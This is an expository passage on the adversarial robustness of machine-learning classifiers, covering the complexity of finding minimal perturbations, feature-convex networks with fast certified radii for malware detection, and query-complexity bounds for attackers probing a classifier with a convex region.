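For inputs of 0s and 1s, Barceló and colleagues measure changes by the Hamming distance, which counts the coordinates that differ. This equals the squared l2 distance, so every comparison of distances is still a linear inequality. But the problem is NP-complete for every odd k, because the attacker can't use values between 0 and 1. Even so, standard solvers for NP-hard problems found the closest counterfactuals within two minutes for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples. The complexity for lp norms with p above 2 remains open.

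### Networks with a convex region by design

A designer can also choose a network that makes one region convex. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* does this for tasks such as malware detection, where only one class, the sensitive one, needs a guarantee. The network assigns the sensitive class when the score g(φ(x)) is positive, where φ is a simple feature map and g is a convex function.

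The designers make g convex by using ReLUs and requiring nonnegative weights between hidden layers and from the last hidden layer to the output. Weights that act directly on the network's input can have either sign. If φ is the identity, the inputs with a score of at most 0 form a convex set, and an attacker who wants to disguise malware has to modify it so that it falls in this set.

The ReLUs can then be replaced with linear inequalities. For each hidden unit, we introduce an unknown t and require t to be at least 0 and at least the unit's input. This allows t to be larger than the unit's true output, but a larger t can only raise the score, and the attacker needs a low one. The boundary distance is therefore the value of a linear program for an l1 or l∞ budget, and of a cone program for an l2 budget.

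A cheaper calculation gives a lower bound. A convex function never falls below its tangent planes, so the score cannot reach 0 sooner than the tangent plane at the current input does. By the formula for the distance to a hyperplane, an attacker needs a budget of at least

g(φ(x)) / (Λ ‖∇g(φ(x))‖∗),

where ∇g is the gradient of g. The constant Λ limits how much φ can stretch distances, and is 1 if φ is the identity. For example, let g(x) = max(x, 0) + max(x − 2, 0) − 1 on the number line. At x = 3, the score is 3 and the slope is 2, so the certified radius is 1.5. The true distance is 2, because the slope falls to 1 below x = 2 and the score reaches 0 only at x = 1.

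The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network and gives the l1, l2 and l∞ radii in under three milliseconds per input. Randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over noisy copies of the input, took nearly two minutes on malware files encoded as 512 × 512 images. The certified l1 radii were similar to or better than those of competing methods, but the l2 and l∞ radii were less impressive. For an l∞ attacker, the dual norm in the denominator tends to grow with the number of pixels.

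Even with the convexity constraint, a network of this type could classify every cat and dog in the CIFAR-10 training set correctly. No picture of a cat in the set is a weighted average of pictures of dogs, so some convex region contains all the dogs and none of the cats. However, the network that the researchers trained without a feature map reached only 73.4% accuracy. For this task, they used a feature map that also supplies the absolute difference between each pixel and the average colour. The tangent-plane bound still holds with this map, but the region in input space may no longer be convex.

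### How many labels an attacker has to see

So far, the attacker has known the classifier. A spammer usually has no access to the filter's weights, but can open an account with the email provider, send messages to it and see which ones get through. Nelson and colleagues ask how many yes/no answers from the classifier an attacker needs to find a perturbation at most 1 + η times as large as the boundary distance. They assume that one of the classifier's two regions is convex and that the attacker can test any point.

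| Attacker's cost | Entering a convex region | Leaving a convex region |
|---|---|---|
| lp with p below 1 | generally hard | polynomially many queries |
| l1 | polynomially many queries | polynomially many queries |
| l2 | polynomially many queries | exponentially many for every fixed η |
| other lp with p above 1, including l∞ | polynomially many queries | exponentially many for small fixed η |

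The number of queries needed to enter a convex region grows roughly as d⁵, and the method succeeds with high probability. It works for every lp norm with p ≥ 1 because all these norms are convex.

An attacker leaving a convex region can check an l1 budget efficiently because the l1 ball has only 2d corners. If all the corners have the original label, then by convexity the whole ball does, and any corner with the other label is a successful attack. So 2d queries, or 1,568 for an MNIST digit, determine whether an attack exists at a given budget, and bisection over budgets approximates the smallest one that allows an attack. The same corners work for p below 1, because the convex hull of the lp "ball" is then the l1 ball. A non-convex cost can therefore be easier to minimize than the l2 norm when leaving a convex region.

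An l2 ball has no corners, so it is not the convex hull of any finite set of points. Suppose the attacker has tested M points just inside a sphere around x, and all of them have the original label. Convexity guarantees only that their convex hull has this label too, and the true region might be no larger than the hull. The attacker can rule out a much smaller perturbation only if the hull contains a ball around x that is nearly as large as the sphere. In the plane, eight queries determine the distance to within about 8%, because a regular octagon contains a circle with 92% of the radius of the circle through its corners.

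In high dimensions, the hull has large gaps unless there are very many points. For accuracy η, every direction from x must be within an angle θ of some tested point, where cos θ = 1/(1 + η). Each point therefore covers a cap of the sphere, and the caps together must cover all of it. A cap with a fixed angle below 90 degrees covers a share of the sphere that shrinks exponentially with the dimension, to at most (sin θ)^(d−2). Since sin²θ = 1 − 1/(1 + η)², the attacker needs at least

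((1 + η)² / ((1 + η)² − 1))^((d−2)/2)

queries in the worst case, unless the initial bounds on the distance are already this accurate. For 784 pixels, that is more than 10^297 queries to get within 10% of the boundary distance, and more than 10^48 to get within a factor of 2. A crude answer is still cheap. The l1 ball contains an l2 ball whose radius is smaller by a factor of √784 = 28, so testing the 1,568 corners is enough to get within a factor of about 28.

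For an l∞ attacker, the hull would have to come close to the 2^d corners of a cube. With 784 pixels, getting within 10% takes more than 10^132 queries.

These lower bounds apply to an attacker who knows only that the region is convex. An attacker who also knows the inequalities of a polytope needs no queries, since the minimum distance to its sides gives the l2 and l∞ distances exactly. If the attacker knows that the classifier is linear, the results for entering a convex region apply because both regions are halfspaces, so polynomially many queries are enough for every lp norm with p ≥ 1.
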